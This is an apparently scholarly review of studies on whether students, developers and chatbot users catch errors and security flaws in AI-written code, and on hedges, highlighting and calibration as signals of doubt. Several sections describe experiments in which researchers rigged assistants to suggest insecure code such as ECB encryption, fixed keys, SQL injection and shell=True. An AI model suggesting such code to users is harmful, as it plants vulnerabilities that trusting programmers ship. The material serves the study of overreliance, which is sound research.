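New programmers may not understand code well enough to see that it is wrong. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 students from a first programming course to read short Python functions written by a language model and predict their output for three inputs. The students succeeded on 32.5% of 160 tasks.

Some of the functions were wrong. One was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the result, but it then reversed the words again. A student who assumes the code matches its description will predict the wrong output. The researchers found that the students' difficulties included this kind of automation bias, a tendency to believe what a machine produces, as well as unfamiliar Python syntax and, for some, reading English as a second language.

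Beginners do better when they can see that an error exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory C course in Auckland. Whenever the assistant wrote correct code, the system tried to replace it with a version with a small bug. The students knew the assistant was likely to make mistakes and could see which tests failed. They were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own unclear request.

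These students could often repair a small bug, but they already knew it was there because a test had failed. An insecure login page can pass its tests, so a programmer has to suspect a problem without that warning.

### Insecure suggestions given to professional developers

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 professional developers worked on three small Python tasks. The developers came from three companies and had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten had a chat-style assistant that wrote code from a description in English, ten had a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had neither. The researchers made both tools suggest insecure code, and told the developers about this and the purpose of the study only afterwards.

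The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and find a website's internet address by running a system command. The planted flaws were an encryption key written into the program, AES in ECB mode, a query open to SQL injection, and `shell=True`, which runs a command through the system shell and can allow command injection.

| Flaw in the finished code | Chat-style assistant | Completion tool | No tool |
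|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Suggestions from the chat-style assistant accounted for 33 of the 34 flaws in its users' code, compared with 13 of 24 for the completion tool. Most people using the completion tool started with a web search and copied an example, so they either never triggered the tool's suggestions or ignored them because they already knew what they wanted to type.

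The reported significance test (χ² = 15.5, p < 0.0005) overstates how certain the differences are. Its value matches a calculation that treats all 118 results in the table as independent, although each developer contributed up to four of them. The gaps for ECB mode and command injection are still large for groups of ten.

Nine of the ten participants without a tool wrote a query open to SQL injection, even though they had no bad suggestion to copy. The same flaw in the other groups is therefore not evidence that people deferred to the assistant, since they would probably have written it anyway.

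The developers without a tool avoided ECB mode and command injection far more often, mostly because they relied on safe examples and defaults rather than because they recognized the danger. Four of them found the same web page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode called EAX. Others chose EAX because the library's documentation recommends it. In the website task, eight used a Python function that avoids the shell by default, and they never considered the setting that would have made it unsafe. The chat-style assistant led to less secure code because it replaced these examples and defaults.

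Security expertise did little to prevent insecure choices. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a secure key. With the completion tool, only one of the four specialists chose a secure encryption mode, compared with all six of the other developers. These groups are too small to show that specialists do worse, and the specialists' knowledge varied. Most knew the security concerns behind the tasks but not good cryptographic practice, and they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One specialist initially chose a secure mode but, while fixing an unrelated error, accepted the insecure ECB mode because the tool suggested it.

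Only three of the ten people with the chat-style assistant avoided any of the flaws. One did the website task without the assistant, because she had found on an earlier task that seeing its code first kept her from considering other solutions. Another left out two insecure suggestions because he doubted that the code would work, and said he would happily have copied it if he had known the tool was reliable. The third, a security specialist, asked for safer code and added a filter against command injection. Oh and colleagues counted that solution as secure, but the filter checks for only two special characters, and several others can also start a second command in a shell.

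Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, about the same two types of tool. About 51% of those who answered said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12% for tools that write code from a description. Only three respondents gave security as a reason for distrust. In the experiment, developers copied much more from the tools that write code from a description, which the survey respondents had trusted less. The two groups were different people, but the contrast is a reason not to infer reliance from trust ratings.

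### Students who distrusted the code and submitted it

In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compared trust and behavior in the same people. They built Bifröst, a classroom system in which an assistant makes insecure suggestions and students then receive feedback on the code they submit. The 61 participants came from an undergraduate security class and had at least two years of programming experience. Fifty-one had completed security coursework, and nine more were taking it.

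In a survey beforehand, 31 of the 61 participants (51%) said they distrusted the security of code from AI tools, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it. All 61 then did two Python tasks that never mentioned security, and were free to change or ignore the assistant's code. For a task on AES encryption, the assistant suggested ECB mode, and 58 participants submitted code with that flaw. For a task on running Linux commands, it suggested `shell=True`, and 60 submitted code that used it.

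Of the 31 distrustful students, 28 still submitted the insecure encryption. All three students who avoided it had expressed distrust, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that skepticism is a useful first step. But even if distrust made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three came from the distrustful group. Two of the three had also named a secure mode in their request, so they avoided the flaw by knowing what to ask for. According to the logs, only one student who received the ECB suggestion replaced it with something safer, and only that student removed `shell=True`.

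Park and colleagues conclude that the students had the security knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. The study can't establish this, because nobody asked the students whether they could find the flaw. A student who has never learned that ECB is weak can distrust the assistant, read every line of its code and still miss the flaw. Having taken a security course doesn't show that a student knows this, since people forget material and courses differ in what they cover. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, 82% of respondents reported some security experience, but only 44 of 238 (18.5%) could identify the vulnerable line in a short AES program when asked to.

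Bifröst also had no group working without the assistant, so the high acceptance rates alone don't show that the assistant caused the flaws. The experiment with professionals tested almost the same two flaws, and only one of nine unaided developers used ECB and only two of ten wrote code open to command injection. Students may differ from professionals, but many would probably have followed the same documentation and defaults. The most likely explanation is that the assistant put the flaws into the students' code and the students left them there out of ignorance and inattention. They didn't need to trust the assistant highly to do this, because someone who knows of no better alternative will use code that works.

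The figure of 60 of 61 may also overstate the number of real security mistakes, because the researchers treated a suggestion as accepted if automatic scanners found the flaw in the final code. The `shell=True` setting is dangerous only when untrusted text can reach the command, which depends on how the program will be used. A student who assumed that only trusted users would run the function had less reason to object.

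To separate ignorance from inattention, researchers could ask participants to mark any insecure lines in the code they had just submitted. Those who found the flaw would have known enough to avoid it. A comparison group working without the assistant would show how often programmers introduce the flaw on their own.

After the tasks, each student received a report that marked the vulnerable code, explained the danger and revealed that the assistant's bad advice had been deliberate. Twenty-one students answered a follow-up survey and could be matched to their earlier replies. Among them, the number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 to 15, and the number who trusted it fell from 4 to 2. The number who gave no particular security reason for their rating fell from 8 to 3.

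The change in trust was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), but a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students had also just learned that researchers had deceived them with a rigged assistant, which would make most people report less trust for a while. They did not do a second programming task, so nobody knows whether they went on to write safer code. Most of the students who were distrustful from the start had submitted insecure code, so a rise in distrust is a weak reason to expect safer code. The explanations of ECB and `shell=True` may have helped more, at least against those two flaws.

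### Whether using an assistant weakens the ability to notice errors

If noticing errors depends on knowledge, an assistant that keeps people from learning could make them worse at supervising it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, and gave a random half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. All the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. They then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors.

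In early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the participants in the group without AI used AI anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure this didn't happen in the main experiment.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so a randomly chosen person from the unaided group would outscore one from the assisted group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports average scores of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance.

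The largest gap was on the debugging questions, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They suggest that people learned from their own mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, and fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the assisted participants by how they had used the assistant:

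| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
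| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored about as well as the unaided group or better, so people who used an assistant did not always learn less. But participants chose how to use it, and curious or capable people may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes, so Anthropic's summary makes no causal claim about the patterns. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

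The participants were new to the library, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little incentive to learn. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would last or grow over months of work.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI but flat or reduced ability without it, depending on how people interact with the system. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although they may already have been struggling. In another observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and concluded, much in line with the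 patterns in the table, that skill suffers when AI replaces practice but may grow faster when AI supplements it.

None of this research tested security, and the benefit of struggling with errors may not extend to it. Programmers who misuse Trio get a warning and have to work out why, but encrypting data in ECB mode produces no warning, with or without an assistant. Programmers would have to learn about that danger from a course, a colleague, the documentation or an explanation from the assistant.

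## Interviews, surveys and records of real use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and often planted the errors. Other researchers have studied how people handle AI answers in their own work by surveying and interviewing them, watching them code, and reading their conversations with chatbots. Most developers describe their trust as moderate or conditional. But when researchers watched a group of engineers work, nearly all the engineers left security out of their requests.

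### How much developers say they trust AI

In Stack Overflow's annual survey of developers, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted AI output rose from 31% to 46%, according to TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*.

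For Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, the company asked people how much they trusted AI output as part of their workflow, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
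| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's latest figure for trust in AI isn't comparable with the one for 2025, because the new answer options let people say when they trust it. Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed any trust, about 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025 (33% according to The Decoder). Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87%, but might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy.

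The meaning of the most popular answer also depends on what people count as verifying. A developer who counts a successful run as verification could choose it truthfully and still accept the MD5 code.

There is little evidence on how trust varies with experience. TechRadar reports that 2.5% of experienced developers highly trusted AI output in 2025. Digital Watch's *Survey finds developers value AI for ideas, not final answers* gives 3.1% for all developers, presumably for the same top rating. The difference is tiny, and neither number describes beginners. The respondents are also not a random sample, because people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

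### What professionals say about checking for security

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, asking directly about security. They also read 190 Reddit posts and comments. The interviewees had worked in the industry for 14.6 years on average, and eight were security experts.

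Most participants, which in this paper means 70 to 85%, did not trust AI suggestions to be secure or even correct. Almost all used assistants to generate code anyway, and many used them for security tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. This is consistent, because a person can distrust a suggestion and fix it before using it, but whether they do depends on how they check it.

Almost all interviewees said they read the generated code first. Many then ran it and fixed what failed, and about half also had colleagues review it. But most cared more about whether the code worked than whether it was secure, and one did not check security at all. A colleague's review may catch problems the first reader missed, but a student working alone does not get that review.

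Some interviewees saw little security risk because they generated only a few lines at a time, and many expected flaws to be easier to spot in short code. Klemmer and colleagues could not test this belief. But a single line can contain an SQL injection flaw, and short code is easier to check only if the reader knows what to look for.

Few interviewees reported security problems with generated code. One who did, a security expert, said the assistant did not hash or salt passwords unless told to, and most of its snippets contained mistakes. Interviewees who had seen no problems may have asked for less risky code or missed the flaws.

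Klemmer and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may also have overstated how much checking they do. The researchers looked for people who dealt with security at least sometimes, so the group was probably more careful than most programmers.

### Engineers who discussed security and then coded

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, compared what engineers said with what they did in the same session. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers with one to five years of experience, and 14 of them then coded with Gemini 2.5 Pro while a researcher watched. In the interviews, which averaged 35 minutes, participants described how they approached security, how confident they were of catching problems, and whether AI had changed their habits.

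Most participants rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and most said they did not fully trust it with security-sensitive code. One compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work he had to check.

Participants then chose whether to write a web function that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a program that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. One person tried all three tasks. The instructions did not mention security.

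After half an hour of talking about security, all or nearly all of the 14 participants asked only for working code in their first prompt. Bappy and colleagues report in the abstract and the main account of their results that none of the 14 mentioned security, but elsewhere they write that 12 left it out, which would mean that two included it.

Two participants found security problems that the instructions had not pointed out. One of them had chosen the profile function. The task stated that each request would contain a user ID and the new profile text, and Gemini's code used that ID to decide whose profile to change. This works when users send their own IDs, but anyone can rewrite another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The participant saw immediately that the code never checked who was making the request.

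The other participant fixed the file upload program and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with requests, and the participant admitted not having thought of them. A security novice could ask the same question without the knowledge needed to spot the missing identity check, but would find it harder to judge the reply.

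The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. One said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job. The whole session lasted only 45 to 60 minutes, which left little time to code, and participants had nothing at stake. Even so, the gap between their words and actions resembles that of the students who distrusted AI code but submitted it, and of the freelancers who said they understood security concepts but stored passwords unsafely.

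Bappy and colleagues also grouped participants by whether they had started work before, during or after the spread of language models. The two who found problems came from different groups. The researchers conclude that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted performance, but two successes are too few to show this. Nobody had more than five years of experience, and three people in the group that supposedly started before 2022 had only two or three years, which doesn't fit with interviews held in late 2025 and early 2026. Participants also chose their own tasks, and some tasks probably had more flaws to find than others.

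The researchers argue that the missing security requests were "not a knowledge failure". They think assistants lead people to describe what a program should do and leave security for later. This explanation is plausible for participants who had just named common vulnerabilities, but someone can know that SQL injection exists without realizing that a profile function must check who is using it.

### Accepting code because it looks right

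Some newer assistants don't need a prompt. Next-edit suggestions, a feature of several code editors, predict the change a programmer will want to make next. The change can cover several lines or be in another file, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Programmers therefore have no request in which to mention security, and can consider it only when they review the suggestion.

Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, surveyed people at a large technology company and an American university about this feature. They kept 269 replies after an attention check, 64% of them from professional developers.

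| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept suggestions because the code looks "clean" | 55.0% |
| Accept code without review to avoid typing something long or complex | 37.9% |
| Always review suggestions thoroughly | 28.6% |
| Only skim suggestions or rarely examine them | 32.0% |
| Give priority to checking the code's logic | 57.2% |
| Explicitly check security | 12.3% |
| Rely only on running tests | 14.9% |

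Tidy code is not a good sign of security, just as fluent writing is not a good sign of accuracy. The 12.3% figure may be too low because the last three rows look like answers to a single-choice question. If so, some people who mainly check the logic may also look at security.

Most respondents knew that the suggestions could be unsafe. About 81% had seen insecure ones, and 62% had seen the editor suggest test data, such as a secret key, for use in a real product. Based on the published shares, about 28% of security specialists had never seen it suggest test data in this way, compared with about 42% of the other respondents.

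Lyu and colleagues conclude that only developers with both a security background and substantial experience reliably detect insecure suggestions. The survey didn't test anyone's ability to detect them, so it can't establish this. Someone who reports never seeing a flaw may have overlooked many or never received one. Many respondents also worked for the same company, and its training and rules may have shaped their habits.

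Code that looks finished can also mislead beginners about their own ability. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues observed 21 novice programmers solving a problem with AI tools, and 20 of them finished. The stronger students used the tools to write code they already had in mind and ignored bad suggestions. Those who struggled often overestimated how well they had done, which the researchers call an illusion of competence. The study was not about security, but beginners who wrongly believe they understand a working program have little reason to check it for security flaws.

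### The reasons people give

Many people accept security advice because they don't know enough to judge it. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues had heard of SQL injection but didn't know how to test for it. Another said of the assistant, "It should know about these things better than me." A participant in the Codex experiment also trusted the machine because they thought it knew more than they did. In the interviews by Klemmer and colleagues, software engineers used AI for security tasks slightly more than security specialists did. The researchers suggest that specialists expected AI to do such tasks badly.

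Even a specialist may be unable to judge code in an unfamiliar programming language. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed a security engineer with almost no experience in Rust, who said they could ask ChatGPT for Rust code but could not tell whether it was correct. Developers mostly use AI for more familiar work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% reported using it to generate code in areas they already knew.

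Other people treat working code as good enough. An engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues usually saves code to the project if it runs and the tests pass. Some participants also described pressure to deliver quickly, and one blamed executives who push AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. Convenience can also make people less careful, even without a deadline. One engineer said he had become lazy with AI tools and no longer read the code line by line.

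Programmers may also see security as outside the task or as someone else's job. "If the feature isn't working, nothing else matters," one participant told Bappy and colleagues. The same participant later asked the assistant about remaining security concerns, so people can sound less careful than they are, as well as more careful. Another engineer left security to code review, and a third was unsure who was responsible for AI-generated code. By contrast, almost all of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees held the person using the assistant responsible.

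Programmers who never noticed a flaw can't explain why they accepted it, so interviews and surveys probably give too much weight to conscious choices, such as saving time, and too little to ignorance. This matters because a longer deadline would not help someone who can't recognize an unsafe function.

### How everyday users react to wrong answers

Many people keep trusting chatbots after seeing them make mistakes. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had encountered a hallucination, a false answer that sounds plausible. When asked how such errors affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss. Some of the large losses happened during the survey, when participants saw an example of a hallucination. Some people whose trust didn't change had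 been skeptical from the beginning.

Among participants, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The first figure is probably too high, because some people who said they verified everything also admitted relying on summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two results are partly compatible, because people who check selectively also accept some answers unchecked.

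People who checked only some answers often considered how much an error would matter, or whether the answer seemed odd. One participant wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Instinct can help people catch an absurd claim, but the MD5 code does not look strange to someone who has never learned how to store passwords.

### What people write back to chatbots

Conversation records show what users did without relying on their memory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations, all from October 2025 or earlier, came from ShareChat, a collection of chats that people had made public, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations.

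A language model sorted the users' messages. It labelled a message "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation (for example, "Are you sure?") and "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. If the user did neither and carried on, the model counted the answer as accepted. It set aside about a quarter of the messages, mostly because they did not clearly respond to a claim or recommendation that the user could check.

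One person reviewed 200 messages the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the first set of labels and 92% of the second. Nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 usable cases. Their reaction was only modestly related to the answer's wording. After adjusting for topic, length, model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty, 23% higher when the chatbot suggested verifying the answer and 83% higher when the chatbot refused a request. Challenges were also more common in each case, and about twice as common relative to acceptance after a refusal.

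These are associations, so they don't show that the wording caused the reaction. A hard question, for example, could make the chatbot hedge and also make the user doubt the answer. The answer features that Biswas and Lin measured predicted users' reactions poorly, with an average AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation predicted them slightly better, at 0.59.

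When seeking technical help, users were more likely to check an answer if it expressed uncertainty, but less likely to challenge it. The ratio of checking to accepting was 8% higher than for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 14% lower. Users may challenge these answers less because they have already been told the answers may be wrong.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of those with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of technical conversations were in this group, compared with 5% of conversations about writing. People who questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but mostly because some conversations had more questioning overall. Within a conversation, whether someone questioned one answer did little to predict whether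 they would question another. In the experiment with the warm and neutral chatbots, checking also depended mostly on the person.

The chatbots seldom gave users a source to inspect. An automatic word search found appeals to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. The search produced many false matches, and the saved records had lost some links, so the real gap is smaller. Yet 93% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey considered it at least somewhat important for AI tools to cite their sources.

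The records contain only what users typed, so the 28.7% does not measure how many answers people verified. A programmer who checked the answer against the documentation and found it correct counts as accepting it, just like one who believed it without checking. The opposite error may also occur in technical conversations, where a user who reports that the code crashed may count as challenging the answer, even though noticing a crash takes no skepticism. Insecure code that runs would not prompt such a report. Biswas and Lin also did not know which answers were right, so they could not tell whether users questioned the wrong ones more often.

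The analysis also leaves out any answer that received no reply. A student who copied the MD5 code, saw the login work and closed the chat would therefore not count as accepting the answer.

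## Trials of stated uncertainty

In the conversation records, users checked answers slightly more often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, but this was only a correlation. Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers choose which answers express uncertainty. In these experiments, hedged sentences and colored numbers led people to accept fewer wrong answers, while clarifying questions led them to accept more wrong answers. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested these methods on programmers doing security tasks.

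### Ways of showing doubt

A system can express doubt in at least five ways, and each needs something different from the model:

| Form | Example for the password code | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged sentence | "I'm not sure this is a safe way to store passwords" | A signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers |
| Number | "60% likely to be secure" | A calibrated probability for that particular claim |
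| Highlighting | The line with MD5 in red | A separate score for each part of the answer, and a cutoff |
| Abstaining | No code | A score for the whole answer, and a cutoff below which the system declines |
| Clarifying question | "Will real people have accounts on this site?" | The ability to notice that the request leaves out something important |

A clarifying question expresses doubt about what the user wants, so the answer that follows can still be wrong. A system that abstains avoids giving a wrong answer but may also withhold a right one.

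Hedges do harm if they are no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers, of which 140 are right, and hedges 60 of them. A user accepts 90% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones. If the assistant hedges at random, 42 hedges fall on right answers and 18 on wrong ones, so the user rejects 21 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones than if it had never hedged. If the assistant can partly tell which answers are wrong, perhaps 10 hedges fall on right answers and 50 on wrong ones, and the user rejects 5 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones.

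| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 126 of 140 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 132 |
| Random hedges | 105 of 140 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 120 |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 121 of 140 (86%) | 29 of 60 (48%) | 152 |

A user makes a good decision by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Random hedges lower acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 15 percentage points. Because most answers are right, the hedges lead the user to reject more right answers than wrong ones, so the user makes fewer good decisions than with no hedges at all.

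The example assumes that the user rejects a hedged answer without checking it. If the hedge leads the user to look up the answer instead, even a random hedge can help, although checking wastes time when the answer was right.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

That seems to have happened in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer from memory, and let them use any source. One group worked without AI, while the other three saw answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong.

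For two of those groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
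| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence, and significantly raised accuracy, compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none were significant.

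The study gives weak evidence that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording. When the researchers compared the two directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy. In the impersonal group, agreement was 71% for hedged answers and 85% for plain ones, a larger gap than in the first-person group (73% and 80%).

The hedges were random and didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so the gain in accuracy probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. They also did better than the control group on wrong answers without a hedge (44% correct, against 33%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful throughout. The researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so that analysis is exploratory.

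Hedges did not remove overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges were still less accurate than people who had no AI. The group without AI also did best overall, which is unsurprising when the assistant is wrong half the time.

A hedge can also fail because people misread it. Most participants thought it meant the system had trouble with the question, but a few thought it was there to avoid liability or comply with restrictions on medical advice. A programmer who mistakes a hedge for legal caution has little reason to check the code.

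Exact wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The very low reliance on "not sure" answers contrasts with the medical experiment, where people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. The full explanation and links that followed the medical hedges may have outweighed them.

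### Highlighting doubtful code

Expressing uncertainty about a whole program doesn't show a programmer which parts to check. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of highlighting the doubtful parts of a program. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlighting. They had up to ten minutes per program.

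The first kind of highlighting marked tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability. The second, which the researchers called an edit model, marked tokens that at least four out of six other programmers had changed when asked to fix the same programs. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters respectively.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
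|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Marking likely edits made people significantly faster than marking improbable tokens did, but the advantage over no highlights narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Participants also rated the edit highlights as more useful, though their average rating was only neutral.

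A token can be improbable because it has many good alternatives. A variable can have dozens of sensible names, so each name has a low probability even though none is a mistake. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token. In one task, Codex's program added an unwanted zero to the end of every result. The edit highlights marked only that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return".

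Programmers changed 65% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Highlighting improbable tokens barely affected how often programmers changed them (26% with highlighting, 23% without).

The edit highlights were a best case, because the researchers built them from corrections to the same programs that participants later saw. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of what its users usually change.

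Highlights can also falsely reassure people about unmarked code. One participant said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In the task with the extra zero, deleting the zero made the program pass the tests, but it still mishandled one special case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted that version, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. The highlights didn't prevent this mistake, though they did not clearly make it more common.

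Participants with less Python experience had more trouble understanding what to do about a highlight. They also passed fewer tests overall. Those with less than a year of experience passed 8%, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. All the participants worked in software, and only four had used Python for less than a year, so the study doesn't show how programming novices would use highlights.

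### Why insecure code may go unmarked

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test security but suggested it as a topic for later work. Their results give reason to doubt that either kind of highlight would mark the MD5 code. If a model suggests MD5 because its training text contains many examples of it, MD5 is a probable token. Highlighting improbable tokens would leave it unmarked and might draw attention to a harmless variable name instead.

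Marking likely edits has a different weakness, because it depends on earlier programmers having noticed and corrected the flaw. Programmers usually fix code that fails, but login code that uses MD5 still works, so many would leave the line alone. An edit model trained on their behavior would then predict that the line needs no change. A model trained only on corrections by security reviewers might do better, but nobody seems to have tested one with users.

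Neither kind of highlight can mark missing code. If a function changes a user's profile without checking who sent the request, the flaw is the missing check, and every line that is there may be correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest margin notes for likely omissions, but these would require a system that can recognize what is missing.

Tests of models without human participants support these doubts. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had models write Python for 100 tasks chosen to invite vulnerabilities, then compared the models' confidence with whether each program worked and resisted a known attack. Only 12% to 17% of the programs from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did both, but the models' confidence, based on token probabilities, was high enough to give a calibration error of about 0.80. At the least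 random setting, every failed Gemini program had a confidence of at least 0.8, so a tool that flagged only programs below 0.8 would have missed them all.

When the researchers asked the models how likely their code was to be secure, the stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but still far too high. Calibration error fell to about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for Gemini. Stated confidence was less reliable in real projects, where the models had to repair known vulnerabilities. In 83% of these cases, GPT-4o-mini produced a patch that failed while stating confidence of 80% or more.

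Siddiq and colleagues counted a program as secure only if it also passed its functional tests, so some of this overconfidence is about broken code rather than insecure code. Their token scores cover whole programs and don't show how probable each insecure line was. Newer models may predict the security of their own code more accurately.

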